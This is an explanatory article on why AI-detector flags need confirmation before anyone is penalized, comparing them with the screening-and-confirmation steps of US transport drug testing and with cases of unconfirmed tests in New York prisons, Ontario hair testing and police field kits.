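# Confirming AI-detector results before acting against the people accused

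## What does a flag from a test tell you about the person flagged?

AI detectors are programs that estimate whether AI made or altered a text, image, video or recording. Many competing text detectors came onto the market in early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and detector results now turn up in misconduct hearings, newsrooms, publishing disputes and courtrooms. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) presents a typical case as a thought experiment. A biology undergraduate hands in a fluent, orderly essay, and the instructor pastes it into a detector, which returns "98% AI-generated" within seconds. If the assignment barred AI help, that result comes close to an accusation of misconduct.

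A flag is a detector result that marks a student's work as AI-made. How much it should count against the student depends first on how the detector reached that result.

### How detectors arrive at a score

The older method measures how predictable the wording is. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, assigns a probability to every word that might come next, so it can be used to measure how probable each word in a finished essay was. Perplexity summarizes these probabilities and is low when the model rated most of the words likely. AI text tends to have low perplexity even when the measuring model is small and old. *Detecting the Machine* (2026), for example, uses five models from the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo families, whose training material overlaps with that of current systems.

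Detectors can flag a person's writing because it is predictable. Ardito (2023) notes in *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* that several detectors flagged the United States Constitution, which appears so often in training data that every model can easily reproduce it. A student who relies on familiar constructions in a second language, or who uses the set phrases of a lab report, can also be flagged without having used AI.

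The leading commercial products rely on trained classifiers instead. The developer collects large amounts of human and AI text and trains a network to tell them apart. Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *GPTZero*, the company's own account of its detector, list 16 million news documents and 1.25 million academic ones among their training data. They also had to remove accidental clues. In one public collection, the human papers were all in lower case with stray spaces around the punctuation, while the AI papers were properly formatted, so a classifier could have scored well from the spacing alone. Pangram, a competitor, trains its model specifically to reduce wrong flags. Its *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) describes pairing human texts with synthetic "mirrors", finding the texts the model wrongly flags in a large pool of human writing, making mirrors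 of those and training again. This reduced wrong flags, including on email, which the company had kept out of the training data.

A flag from a good detector is real evidence, but an instructor can't check it against a source, as they can with the passage a plagiarism checker links to. Ardito objects that nobody can independently check a detector's result. GPTZero highlights the sentences that most affected its score, which helps a reader understand the score but gives no further evidence of where the sentences came from.

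Image detectors look for marks that the generating process leaves in the pixels. Some generators enlarge a small grid of numbers into a full picture, which can leave a faint regular pattern. It is invisible to the eye but appears as spikes when a program breaks the image into its spatial frequencies. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) notes that the pattern is subtler in images from diffusion models, a newer family of generators, and that JPEG compression, blurring or resizing can weaken or remove such traces. Other detectors have a generator rebuild the image and measure how closely the copy matches. According to *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), a generator's fingerprint depends on its internal weights and sampling procedure, so it changes with every release.

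*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) found that when AI has repainted only part of a photograph, general-purpose detectors respond to traces that the generator's processing leaves across the whole picture, and fail to locate the repainted part. A flag on a photograph is therefore evidence about how software processed the file, and much weaker evidence about which part of the scene, if any, is false.

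### What the number on the screen measures

Schnell writes that "98%" might mean the probability that AI wrote the essay, the fraction of it that looks AI-written, a measure of similarity, or a raw model score rescaled to resemble a probability. Vendors differ on this. Turnitin, the plagiarism software many universities use, defines its percentage in the help page *AI Writing Detection* as the share of qualifying text, meaning long-form prose, that its model attributes to AI. A Turnitin score of 98% therefore describes how much of the text was flagged, not how likely it is that AI wrote the essay. Turnitin also marks scores from 1 to 20 with an asterisk because its testing found more wrong flags in that range.

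GPTZero labels documents as human, AI or mixed, and gives each label a confidence grade. Adam and colleagues explain that, without the mixed category, a score of 50% could indicate either certainty that half the text is AI-made or an even chance that all of it is.

A detector flags a text when its score reaches a cutoff, so the share of human-written texts it wrongly flags depends on where the cutoff is set. *Who Writes What* (2025) reproduces figures for older open-source detectors run on human-written text. One of them, Fast-DetectGPT, wrongly flagged 47.3% of the texts with the cutoff at 0.25 and 1.7% with the cutoff at 0.95.

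A detector's false positive rate is the share of human-written texts it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of AI-written texts it misses. Lowering the cutoff for a flag reduces misses but adds false positives. Both rates also vary with the material being tested. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a study that scored more than five million web pages, found that an open version of Pangram made fewer false positives than a perplexity-based rival on .gov and .edu sites, but more on .com sites.

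### How many flags are right

Suppose 1,000 people hand in work and 100 of them broke the rule on AI. The detector catches 90% of rule-breakers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It produces 90 correct flags and 9 wrong ones from the 900 honest writers, so 91% of the flags are correct. Now suppose only 10 people broke the rule. The same detector produces 9 correct flags and about 10 wrong ones, so fewer than half of the flags are correct.

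Nothing about the software changed between those two cases. What changed is the base rate, the share of the tested group that really did the thing. The share of flagged items that are truly positive is the positive predictive value, and it depends on the base rate as much as on the test. If b is the base rate, s the share of true cases the test catches and f the false positive rate, then:

positive predictive value = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

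| Rule-breakers among 1,000 writers | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 5 | 99% |
| 100 | 90 | 9 | 91% |
| 10 | 9 | about 10 | 48% |
| 1 | about 1 | about 10 | 8% |

The problem is worse with a less accurate test. Schnell considers a detector that is right 95% of the time on both AI and human essays. If 1% of essays are AI-made, only about 16% of its flags are right; if half are, 95% are right. A vendor's claim of "99% accurate" doesn't answer the instructor's question for the same reason. The vendor counts flags on texts of known origin, but the instructor has a flagged text and wants to know its origin.

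Base rates, usually raised in defense of the accused, can also make a flag more credible. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero over nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's program that forbade AI help from 2023 on. In 2025 it flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants. In the three application cycles before applicants could have made much use of ChatGPT, the same setting flagged between 0.5% and 1.4% of applicants, presumably all wrongly. If the rate of wrong flags in 2025 was no higher than 1.4%, at most about one in forty flagged applicants was flagged wrongly. That assumes human writing has not changed since 2022, and it may have. Ardito warned that detectors trained on older text could start to misclassify new human writing as the language changes.

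In an ordinary class nobody knows the base rate, and it can differ sharply between groups that look alike from outside. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 27.5% of pages on the least-connected websites contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, against 11.6% on the most central ones. The base rate is sometimes high among essays that an instructor already found suspicious. But if she suspected them because the prose was smooth, even and slightly generic, the detector's score rests on the same feature of the text, and she is counting one piece of evidence twice.

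A detector run over a whole class is a screening test, a cheap first test given to many people that can be expected to produce some false positives. The usual remedy is to give the flagged items a confirmatory test, which is more specific and works on a different principle. Workplace drug testing follows this pattern. In the bad case above, the detector produced 9 right flags and about 10 wrong ones. If those 19 go through a second test with the same error rates, about 8 of the right flags and, on average, 0.1 of the wrong ones remain, so roughly 99% of the remaining flags are right. The second test also clears about one rule-breaker whom the first test had caught.

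That result does not hold if the two tests make the same mistakes. Running the same detector again will mostly return the same answer, and using another detector from the same company may be little better. Visokay and colleagues chose not to use the commercial Pangram 4 as an additional test alongside the open Pangram model because their errors were too closely correlated.

### One student, forty essays

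A false positive rate can be measured per document or per person, and the difference matters a great deal to students and professional writers. *Accused* (2023), a study of students' online discussions of allegations of AI use, applies one vendor's claimed rate of 0.02% per document to a university of 20,000 students who each hand in 20 assignments a year. At that rate, the detector would wrongly flag 80 of the 400,000 documents each year.

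If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest essays, a student who honestly writes 40 essays has a 1 − 0.99^40, or 33%, chance of at least one wrong flag. Ardito does the same calculation for 70 pieces of work and gets 50.5%. Both calculations assume that errors are independent from essay to essay and fall on students at random. That is not quite true, because students bring the same habits to each essay, so a detector that misreads a student's style once will tend to misread it again.

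Suppose 1,000 honest students write 40 essays each, and a detector wrongly flags 400 of those essays, or 1%. If the errors are independent, about 331 students get flagged, nearly all of them once or twice. If the errors instead all fall on 20 students whose prose trips the detector half the time, those 20 get about 20 flags each and the other 980 get none. The published error rate is the same in both cases, but in the second a committee may mistake repeated flags for corroboration. The chance of wrong flags on three particular essays is one in a million for a student with the average 1% error rate, but one in eight for one of those 20 students.

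Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, models each student as having a personal false positive rate, with the advertised figure an average over all of them. Suppose a share p of students write so much like AI that no test can flag AI text more than d percentage points more often than it flags their work. Then a detector that catches a share c of AI text must wrongly flag, on average, at least p × (c − d) of honest work. With p at 10%, c at 80% and d at 5 percentage points, that comes to 7.5%. If a university insists that no student may face more than a 1% risk of being wrongly flagged, and the same 5-point limit applies to its most AI-like writer, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI text.

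The algebra is sound, but Garland picked those values for illustration, and nobody has measured p or d directly. The admissions data suggest that p can be far smaller. GPTZero's strictest setting wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of essays in any year before ChatGPT. If that setting catches 80% of AI essays and d is again 5 points, p is at most 0.4% of those applicants.

False flags clustered only mildly in that group too. On its loosest setting, GPTZero wrongly flagged 1.4% of the 2020 essays. With about five essays per applicant, independent errors would have affected 6.8% of applicants, and the actual figure was 6.4%. However, five short essays in one application are far less writing than four years of coursework, and Isley and colleagues did not follow any writer over time. It seems safest to treat the 33% as an upper estimate of the share of honest students that a detector with a 1% false-positive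 rate would ever flag, and to expect it to flag those students more than once.

### Three claims in one accusation

The charge against the biology student combines three claims: the essay looks AI-made, AI made it, and the student broke a rule. A detector score is direct evidence only about the first.

Editing a text's style can change its detector score even though the author stays the same. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, compared 135,389 documents by non-native English writers before and after professional editing. The same edits raised the scores of some detectors and lowered those of others, and heavier editing was associated with larger changes.

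To conclude from a flag that "AI made it", you have to judge how likely a person was to have produced the same text. Schnell points out that certainty would require a text no human could have written, which is hard to claim of an undergraduate essay. "AI made it" is also vague, since a student may draft alone and have AI correct the grammar, or accept an AI outline and write every sentence. Ardito imagines Alice, who writes her own essay and then takes many of a chatbot's suggestions, and Bob, who generates his minutes before the deadline and makes a few edits. Alice may well get the higher score, since her final wording came straight from the model. Detectors have improved on this since 2023. GPTZero now has a separate label for human text that AI has polished, and in the company's own test it was right for 4,175 of 4,631 such texts. But that label sits under the general heading "AI", so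 an instructor who reads only the top line will still see Alice's essay as AI-written.

Whether Alice broke a rule depends on what the rule was. The master's program in the admissions study made applicants sign a statement that they had not used generative AI, so "this person broke the rule" follows easily from "AI wrote this." In a course that allows language polishing, that conclusion doesn't follow even if the detector is entirely correct. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) counts flags on abstracts that AI had refined. Whether those flags are successful detections or false accusations depends on whether refined text counts as AI writing or as the author's own work. A student can also break the rule without being flagged, by taking the thesis and supporting points from a chatbot and writing every word alone.

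## How does a drug test get from a first positive to a penalty?

American transport employers must test truck drivers, pilots, train crews and others in safety-sensitive jobs for drugs. They pick some of these workers at random, without suspicion, so the first test is a screening test, like an AI detector run on a whole class's work.

Part 40 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations governs what happens next. The Department of Transportation first issued it in 1988, and the online version, eCFR's *Procedures for Transportation Workplace Drug and Alcohol Testing Programs*, gives the text as of July 2026. The laboratory science comes from the Mandatory Guidelines, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) writes for testing federal employees. A 1991 law requires the transport department to follow them on laboratory methods and the minimum list of drugs.

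Suppose a truck driver's name comes up in a random draw the day after she has eaten a lot of poppy-seed pastry.

### At the collection site

The collector first checks the employee's identity. Under § 40.61 the employee needs a photo ID from her employer or a government body, and photocopies aren't accepted. If she has none, a representative of the employer may vouch for her, but a co-worker may not. The collector has already shut off the taps, put blue dye in the toilet and removed the soap so that nobody can dilute or tamper with a sample. The employee leaves her coat and bag outside, empties her pockets and washes her hands. The collector must also tell her not to list her medications on the form; she can discuss them later with a physician.

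She has to produce at least 45 mL of urine. Within four minutes, the collector reads a temperature strip on the container, which should show 32 to 38 °C. A reading outside that range suggests that the urine did not come straight from her body, so she must immediately give a second sample while an observer of the same sex watches her urinate. Part 40 has allowed saliva tests, which would be less intrusive, since 2023, but they cannot be used until HHS has certified at least two laboratories to run them. Lockridge (2026), in *Drug-Testing Changes Keep Trucking Waiting*, reported in November that trucking fleets still could not use saliva tests to meet the federal requirements.

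Under § 40.71, the collector then pours the urine into two bottles while the driver watches. At least 30 mL goes into bottle A, the primary specimen, and at least 15 mL into bottle B, the split specimen, which stays sealed in case she wants a retest. The collector caps both bottles, puts tamper-evident seals over the caps and down the sides, and dates the seals. The driver initials them to certify that the bottles hold her urine.

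She also signs the Federal Drug Testing Custody and Control Form, on which the collector records the time, the date and the delivery service that will carry the bottles. The laboratory, the reviewing physician, the employer, the collector and the driver each get a copy. The laboratory's copy identifies her by number instead of by name.

Later steps depend heavily on this paperwork. Both bottles are filled from one container, so if the collector mixed up two drivers' containers before sealing the bottles, retesting bottle B would repeat the mistake. The driver can't settle the matter with a DNA test either, because § 40.13 forbids laboratories to make these specimens available for one. Her best protection against a mix-up is to watch the pouring and sealing, and to raise any objection before she initials anything.

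### In the laboratory

Only a laboratory that HHS has certified, or a foreign one that the transport department has approved, may test the sample. Staff first check the packaging for the "fatal flaws" listed in Section 40.83, such as a missing form, a broken seal or a specimen number that differs between bottle and form. If they find one, they stop, and the reviewing physician cancels the test. A cancelled test counts as neither positive nor negative. Smaller defects, such as a missing signature on the custody statement, can be corrected within five business days.

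The laboratory then runs validity tests to check whether the liquid is normal human urine. It measures acidity, looks for oxidizing chemicals that can destroy traces of a drug, and measures creatinine, a waste product from muscle. If creatinine is low, it also measures specific gravity, or density. Under § 40.88, a sample counts as substituted when its creatinine is below 2 mg per deciliter and its specific gravity is outside set limits in tests of two separate portions.

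A substituted or adulterated sample can lead to the same penalty as a positive test, since the rules treat it as a refusal to take the test. The worker may argue that her body produced the urine naturally, but she has to prove it with medical evidence, and her weight or diet is not enough. Whether that is fair to people with unusual physiology is unsettled. Garner-Bunch (2026), in *USDOT seeks public input on proposed changes to drug-testing procedures*, reported in September on a petition for additional medical review of workers with abnormal urine samples.

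The search for drugs starts with an immunoassay. The test kit contains antibodies, proteins that bind to molecules of a particular shape. In the usual design, any drug in the urine competes with a labeled version of the same drug for places on the antibodies, and the change in signal shows roughly how much drug there is. The method is fast and cheap, but an antibody binds to only part of a molecule, so it can also bind to other molecules with a similar part. Pseudoephedrine, a common decongestant, can set off some amphetamine kits. The rules require some of this cross-reactivity when one kit covers a pair of related drugs, such as codeine and morphine. The laboratory calibrates the kit with one of the drugs, and the kit must respond to the other at least 80% as strongly.

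If the reading falls below the cutoff, the laboratory reports a negative and the process ends. If it is at or above the cutoff, the laboratory must run a confirmatory test on a fresh portion of the urine, using chromatography and mass spectrometry. Chromatography sends the mixture through a long, narrow column, where different molecules travel at different speeds and so emerge at different times. The mass spectrometer then gives the emerging molecules an electric charge, usually breaks them into fragments, and measures the fragments' masses. A substance counts as morphine only if it emerges at the expected time and produces the expected fragments in the expected proportions. The laboratory also adds a known amount of specially labeled morphine and compares its signal with that of the morphine from the urine to calculate the concentration.

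A decongestant can cause a false positive on the first test by binding to its antibodies. In the second test, the decongestant emerges at a different time from the drug being tested for and breaks up differently, so the person who took it is cleared. The two methods go wrong for different reasons, unlike two runs of the same AI detector.

### Why the second cutoff is often lower

For marijuana, the first test's cutoff is 50 nanograms (billionths of a gram) per milliliter and the second's is 15. For cocaine, they are 150 and 100. The second test, though more exact, has lower cutoffs because the two tests measure different things. The body turns marijuana into several related compounds, and the antibodies in the first test respond to many of them together. The mass spectrometer in the second test measures only one, THCA, so the same urine gives a smaller number.

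A footnote to § 40.85 supports this. If a laboratory's first test uses another technology that measures only THCA, the cutoff must be 15 ng/mL for both the first and confirmatory tests. If the technology measures only the cocaine breakdown product, the cutoff must be 100 ng/mL for both.

Only samples that reach 50 on the first test get a second one, so the second test's lower cutoff can't catch anyone the first test missed. A driver whose urine reads 40 on the immunoassay tests negative, even if it contains 20 nanograms of THCA per milliliter and would have failed the confirmatory test. The system's designers accepted some misses in exchange for a cheap first test.

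Even mass spectrometry can leave the source of a drug unclear. A standard confirmatory test does not distinguish between the two mirror-image forms of methamphetamine. One is the main form in the street drug, and the other is the active ingredient in some nasal inhalers sold over the counter in the United States. Section 40.141 therefore lets the reviewing physician order an extra test that separates them. The physician can also order a test for THC-V, a compound found in the cannabis plant but not in the synthetic THC used in some prescription capsules.

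### The physician between the laboratory and the employer

The laboratory may send its result only to the medical review officer, a licensed physician who has trained in drug testing and passed an examination, and who must pass another every five years. The laboratory may not employ the officer who reviews its results or recommend one to an employer. Section 40.123 describes the officer as an "independent and impartial 'gatekeeper'".

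Until the review is over, the officer must not tell the employer that the laboratory found anything, even if the officer is on the company's payroll. The employer also needs a waiver to take the driver off the road before the review ends, a practice regulators call "stand-down". The Department of Transportation (2000) reconsidered its ban on stand-down when it rewrote Part 40.

Employers who wanted stand-down cited safety and liability. They said no one should have to let a pilot keep flying after a confirmed positive, and that physicians overturned few such results. Unions and some employers replied that colleagues would work out why someone was off the schedule, and that a later negative would not repair the person's reputation. One trucking association pointed out that a unionized carrier that assigns routes by seniority could not remove a driver without the other drivers knowing.

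The department knew of no drug-related accident during the waiting period, but this is modest evidence because the wait is usually short and few accidents of any kind would happen in that time. The department kept the ban but let employers apply for waivers, partly because its internal testing program already stood down some air traffic controllers. An employer with a waiver must keep paying the worker, must normally end the stand-down within five days, and may not keep a record of the laboratory positive if the physician overturns it.

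The review is mainly a conversation, in person or by telephone, in which the officer tells the driver which drug the laboratory found and asks for an explanation. If the officer can't reach her, the employer's representative asks her to call, without knowing why. She then has 72 hours to do so. If she doesn't, or if she declines to talk, the officer may verify the result without hearing from her. She can ask to reopen the case within 60 days if illness or something similar kept her from responding.

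For most drugs, § 40.137 puts the burden of proof on the worker. A driver who tests positive for oxycodone, a prescription painkiller, has to show a legally valid prescription at the interview, or within five more days if the officer thinks the evidence is likely to arrive. The officer checks that the records are genuine, often by calling the pharmacy, but may not question whether the doctor should have prescribed the drug. If the prescription holds up, the officer tells the employer only that the test was negative. Even then, if the officer thinks the medicine makes driving unsafe, the driver's own doctor has five business days to discuss a change before the officer warns the employer.

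Some explanations don't count, even if they are true. Section 40.151 excludes claims that a drink was spiked or that the worker unknowingly ate a marijuana brownie. It also excludes explanations based on hemp products, a doctor's recommendation of marijuana under state law, or a negative result from a test the worker arranged herself. A verified positive therefore establishes that the drug was in her body without an accepted medical reason, but not that she chose to take it. The rule-makers made the accusation provable by leaving intent out of it, so the rare worker whose drink really was spiked can still be penalized.

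### Poppy seeds

The pastry-eating driver's problem is harder, because neither laboratory test is wrong. Poppy seeds can carry traces of morphine and codeine from the plant, and someone who eats enough of them will have morphine in her urine. The immunoassay detects the morphine, the mass spectrometer identifies it correctly, and a retest of bottle B would find it too. The error comes afterwards, when somebody concludes from the morphine that she used an illegal drug.

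As a first remedy, HHS raised the cutoff for opiates from 300 to 2,000 nanograms per milliliter in 1998, largely because poppy seeds and prescribed codeine accounted for so many of the positives. Laboratories also look for 6-acetylmorphine, which the body makes from heroin but not from poppy seeds. If the laboratory confirms its presence, § 40.139 requires the officer to verify the test as positive.

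If the driver's result is 3,000 for morphine, with no 6-acetylmorphine, the officer has the burden of proof, as with any such result between 2,000 and 15,000. The officer needs clinical evidence that she used opiates without authorization, such as fresh needle tracks, signs of intoxication or withdrawal, or a history of use recent enough to account for the result. Checking for needle tracks or withdrawal symptoms requires a face-to-face examination. If the officer finds no such evidence, the officer must report the result as negative, and the driver does not have to prove that she ate the pastry. An admission counts only if it is for the drug the laboratory found. If the laboratory found codeine and the worker admits only to misusing hydrocodone, another opioid, the officer may not verify the codeine result as positive. At 15,000 and above, the worker has the burden of proof and food no longer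 counts as an explanation.

This protects innocent people, but it is cumbersome. In *Procedures for Transportation Workplace Drug and Alcohol Testing Programs* (2025), a proposal to amend Part 40, the Department of Transportation relays complaints from review officers that they have trouble finding physicians to do the examinations, most of which end in a negative. The cases are rare. Using 2023 figures from four laboratories that handle about 44% of transport tests, the department counted about 1,782 morphine results between 2,000 and 15,000 among 6.8 million tests, or roughly one in 3,800.

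HHS has since chosen a simpler rule for federal employees. SAMHSA (2023), the HHS agency in charge of the Mandatory Guidelines, raised the confirmatory cutoff for morphine to 4,000, effective February 2024, and dropped the search for clinical evidence. HHS concluded from feeding studies that morphine rose above 4,000 only when people deliberately ate 15 grams or more of raw or unwashed poppy seeds, amounts the volunteers found intolerable or barely tolerable. The transport department proposed the same change in September 2025, but the eCFR text of July 2026 still has the 2,000 cutoff and the clinical examination. A reading of 3,000 is therefore negative for a federal office worker, while a truck driver with the same reading gets a call from a physician and perhaps an examination.

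The proposed rule would not favor every worker. Under the current transport rule, a driver with a reading of 8,000 is cleared unless the officer finds clinical evidence against her. Under the proposal, she would have to show a prescription or lose her case. Of the 1,782 results, 883 fell between 4,000 and 15,000. Judging whether any of those people were innocent depends on how well the feeding studies represent what people eat, since the morphine content of seeds varies from batch to batch. Negative clinical examinations don't settle the question, because someone who took a few of a relative's codeine tablets would have no needle tracks either.

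### Removal and the second bottle

When the officer reports a verified positive, Section 40.23 requires the employer to take the driver off safety-sensitive work immediately, without waiting for the paperwork or a retest. She can't go back until she has completed a return-to-duty process that includes an evaluation by a substance abuse professional. Part 40 leaves the decision to dismiss her to the employer. Employers who later consider her for similar work have to check her testing record for the previous two years.

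The officer must also tell her that she can have bottle B tested. She has 72 hours from that notice to ask, by phone or in writing, or longer if something such as a serious injury kept her from asking in time. The employer must make sure the test happens even if she can't pay, though it may seek repayment later. The first laboratory sends the bottle, with its seal unbroken, to a second certified laboratory.

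The second laboratory looks only for the drug that the first one reported, and § 40.177 requires it to ignore the cutoff. Drug concentrations can fall in storage, so a lower number does not show that the first result was wrong. The retest can therefore expose a mix-up, a contaminated portion or a misidentification in the first laboratory, but it won't help a worker whose first result was barely above the cutoff. If bottle A contained 105 nanograms of the cocaine breakdown product against a cutoff of 100, and bottle B contains 60, the positive result stands.

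If the second laboratory can't find the drug, it runs validity tests to look for a reason and may send the sample to a third laboratory. If the result still isn't reconfirmed, the officer cancels the test and reports the failure to the transport department. The officer also cancels the test if bottle B has leaked or gone missing, but the driver must then give a new sample under observation, with no warning. In either case, she has been off the road while waiting for the laboratories, because the ban on stand-down protects her only until the officer's decision and no equivalent rule covers the time between that decision and the retest.

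Drug testing in sport also splits the athlete's sample into two bottles, A and B. If a laboratory finds a banned substance in the A sample, the athlete can ask for the B sample to be analyzed and can attend its opening. If the B sample does not confirm the first result, the finding is dropped.

The table lists the steps in order.

| Step | Sections of Part 40 | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Photo ID | § 40.61 | Another person giving the sample |
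| Secured site and temperature check | §§ 40.43, 40.65 | Diluted, doctored or smuggled urine |
| Sealing and initialing in front of the worker | § 40.71 | Bottles switched or opened after collection |
| Custody form and inspection on arrival | §§ 40.79, 40.83 | Mismatched labels, broken seals, missing records |
| Validity tests | §§ 40.86–40.90 | Liquid that is not normal human urine |
| Immunoassay | § 40.85 | None by itself; it selects the samples that need a second test |
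| Chromatography with mass spectrometry | § 40.85 | Look-alike molecules that set off the antibodies |
| Ban on early removal | §§ 40.21, 40.129 | Exposure of a worker whom the physician later clears |
| Medical review | §§ 40.121–40.151 | Correct chemistry with an innocent cause, such as a prescription or poppy seeds |
| Test of bottle B | §§ 40.171–40.187 | Mix-ups, contamination or misidentification in the first laboratory |

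## How well have the drug-testing safeguards worked?

Some of the best evidence on these safeguards comes from places that ran a cheap first test and skipped the confirmation that should follow it. New York's prisons did this with urine, a Toronto hospital laboratory with hair, and American police with suspicious powders and pills.

### New York's prisons: the same test twice

In January 2019, New York's prison system began testing urine with immunoassay kits from Microgenics, a subsidiary of Thermo Fisher Scientific. Officers tested people on suspicion, at random, and as a condition of programs such as family visits. By August, 2,199 of 24,228 people had tested positive for buprenorphine, an opioid that doctors prescribe for addiction. According to the New York State Inspector General's *Investigation of New York State Department of Corrections and Community Supervision* (2022), the prisons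 punished 1,632 of them, 1,280 with confinement. The department couldn't say how often other misconduct had contributed to the punishment.

Prison policy required a second test, which staff called a "confirmatory test", before anyone faced a charge. For this second test, officers ran the same urine again with the same kit on the same machine. The manufacturer's instructions required a more specific method, preferably chromatography with mass spectrometry. The department's own parole division had been sending positives to an outside laboratory for that kind of test for more than 20 years.

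In July 2019, a Microgenics technician reran six positive samples from Eastern Correctional Facility, and all six tested positive again. In August, an outside laboratory tested six other positives from the same prison with a more specific method and found buprenorphine in only one.

| Positives checked by outside laboratories | Samples | Not confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Buprenorphine, Eastern Correctional Facility, August 2019 | 6 | 5 |
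| Buprenorphine, sent through Microgenics, August 2019 | 6 | 4 |
| All drugs then tested for, November 2019 to March 2020 | 140 | 39 |

In the second group, each sample was divided between two laboratories, much like a split specimen. The Massachusetts laboratory found no buprenorphine in four samples. The German laboratory found none in two of those four and traces too small to count as positive in the other two.

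Of the 39 errors in the last group, 25 were for synthetic cannabinoids, 12 for THC and two for opiates. These counts don't show which kits were least reliable, because the laboratory may have received far more positives for one drug than for another. But 28% of positives failed confirmation even after the prisons stopped testing for buprenorphine. This figure is approximate because the laboratory ran another 175 tests that the department never entered in its database.

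A second positive from the same person could also mislead officials. A woman at Albion Correctional Facility, who had never failed a test in more than two years in prison, tested positive for synthetic cannabinoids in January 2019. She spent 40 days confined to her cell and 45 in solitary, and lost visits with her three children. In March, while in solitary, she tested positive again. If something other than a drug caused the first positive, it could easily have caused the second.

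### Why the accuracy figures gave no warning

The department based its policy on *Peranzo v. Coughlin*, a 1987 decision in which a federal judge accepted two runs of another company's kit as sufficient evidence for prison discipline. The judge relied on the prisons' record of 98.7% accuracy in proficiency tests, in which staff analyze samples of known content. The Inspector General found that those samples were solutions with or without the target drug, and that none contained the other substances that can set off the antibodies. The scores therefore did not show how the kit performed on urine from people taking several medicines.

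Microgenics later cited a 98% accuracy figure for its buprenorphine kit. If that meant the kit wrongly flagged 2% of people who had taken no buprenorphine, testing 24,228 people once each would produce at most about 485 false positives, less than a quarter of the 2,199 positives. If nine in twelve positives were wrong, as in the two August groups, about 1,650 would be false, and the kit would have flagged about 7% of people without the drug in their urine. Twelve samples, gathered during an inquiry into complaints, can't show whether 2% or 7% is closer to the true rate.

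The department had also seen a cross-reaction before it signed the contract. In a trial that ended in January 2017, an earlier Microgenics kit gave a positive result for buprenorphine, but the existing supplier's kit did not. The company attributed the positive result to the prisoner's prescribed Tylenol with codeine and promised a newer version of the kit.

### How the prison errors came to light

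Prisoners were the first to complain. At Attica, staff asked Microgenics to investigate, and its technicians found no errors in March or May, as would be expected if the machines were working as designed. In June, Prisoners' Legal Services of New York wrote to the department about four people at Albion with no history of drug use in prison. Many of their tests had taken place in programs where they knew testing was routine. The lawyers argued that all four were very unlikely to have started using drugs at that moment, and that faulty equipment was the better explanation.

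Charles Kelly, an associate commissioner, learned on August 12 that five of the six samples from Eastern had failed confirmation. The five people were still confined, and Kelly took no immediate action. He later told investigators that he believed the samples had degraded. Microgenics never told the department that the two outside laboratories had found four false positives among the six samples it sent them.

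On August 19 the department stopped disciplining people for positive buprenorphine tests. It waited until September 10 to end punishments already under way, then released 140 people from confinement and began clearing records. In November, on the Inspector General's advice, it stopped acting on any unconfirmed positive. Since testing resumed in 2021, an outside laboratory has had to confirm each positive result. The Inspector General counted 35 other states with policies on confirmation and six states besides New York that had punished prisoners without confirming their results.

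The reform did not at first cover the kits that officers used to test suspected drugs found in the prisons. A complaint in August 2020 led to a second report, the New York State Inspector General's *Investigation of the NYSDCCS Contraband Drug Testing Program* (2023). According to Newsday (2023), the prisons had punished more than 2,000 people after false positives. The department has since arranged outside confirmation for these tests as well.

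### Hair tests in Ontario

Hair keeps traces of drugs for months, so testing it appealed to agencies checking whether a parent had stopped using drugs. Between 2005 and 2015, the Motherisk laboratory at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children tested more than 24,000 hair samples from over 16,000 people for child-protection purposes, according to the Ontario government's *Harmful impacts*. For about the first half of that period, the laboratory reported drug findings from immunoassays without confirming them by mass spectrometry.

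The problem surfaced in 2014, when experts disagreed about the laboratory's method in an Ontario appeal. A 2015 review by the judge Susan Lang found the testing "inadequate and unreliable" for child-protection and criminal cases. Ontario told its child-protection agencies to stop using the tests, and the hospital apologized and closed the program. The Toronto Star found that New Brunswick and Nova Scotia kept using hair tests after Lang's review in decisions about permanently removing children from their parents.

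A commission under Judith Beaman, a retired judge, then reviewed nearly 1,300 child-welfare cases. It identified 56 in which the flawed tests had led to families being "broken apart", according to a summary on the Smith Forensic Blog (2018). That is about 4% of the cases, but it isn't the laboratory's error rate, since a wrong result could be in a file without deciding the outcome.

Little of this harm could be undone. rdnewsNOW's *Discredited hair-testing program harmed vulnerable families across Ontario* (2018) describes the harm as extensive and "potentially irreversible". The New York prisons could release someone from solitary and erase a record, but a court can't easily return a child who has spent years with an adoptive family.

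A similar dispute arose in Michigan over drug tests in child-protection cases. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that Averhealth, a testing company, had billed the state for positive saliva tests that it had not confirmed with a mass spectrometry method different from its screening method. A whistleblower, Sarah Riley, had also brought claims against the company. Averhealth paid $1,344,621 to settle, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Averhealth To Pay Over $1.3 Million To Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*.

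### Roadside kits and guilty pleas

Police officers can test a suspicious powder by putting a little of it into a pouch of chemicals and watching for a change of color. Some legal substances produce the same color as illegal drugs, so a laboratory should analyze the material before a court convicts anyone. Often this doesn't happen because the defendant pleads guilty first. *Positively Wrong* (Salazar, 2016) summarizes an investigation by the news organization ProPublica, which found that such tests had become the only evidence behind thousands of guilty pleas. Some of the mistakes came to light in Houston, where the crime laboratory kept testing seized material after defendants had pleaded guilty.

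Miller, Heaton and Sturges (2023), in *Guilty until Proven Innocent*, surveyed agencies across the country and combined their answers with national arrest figures. They estimated that police make about 773,000 arrests a year based on field tests, and that about 30,000 of the people arrested, or one in 26, are wrongly arrested because of the tests. Both numbers are projections, and the Roadside Drug Test Innocence Alliance paid for part of the work.

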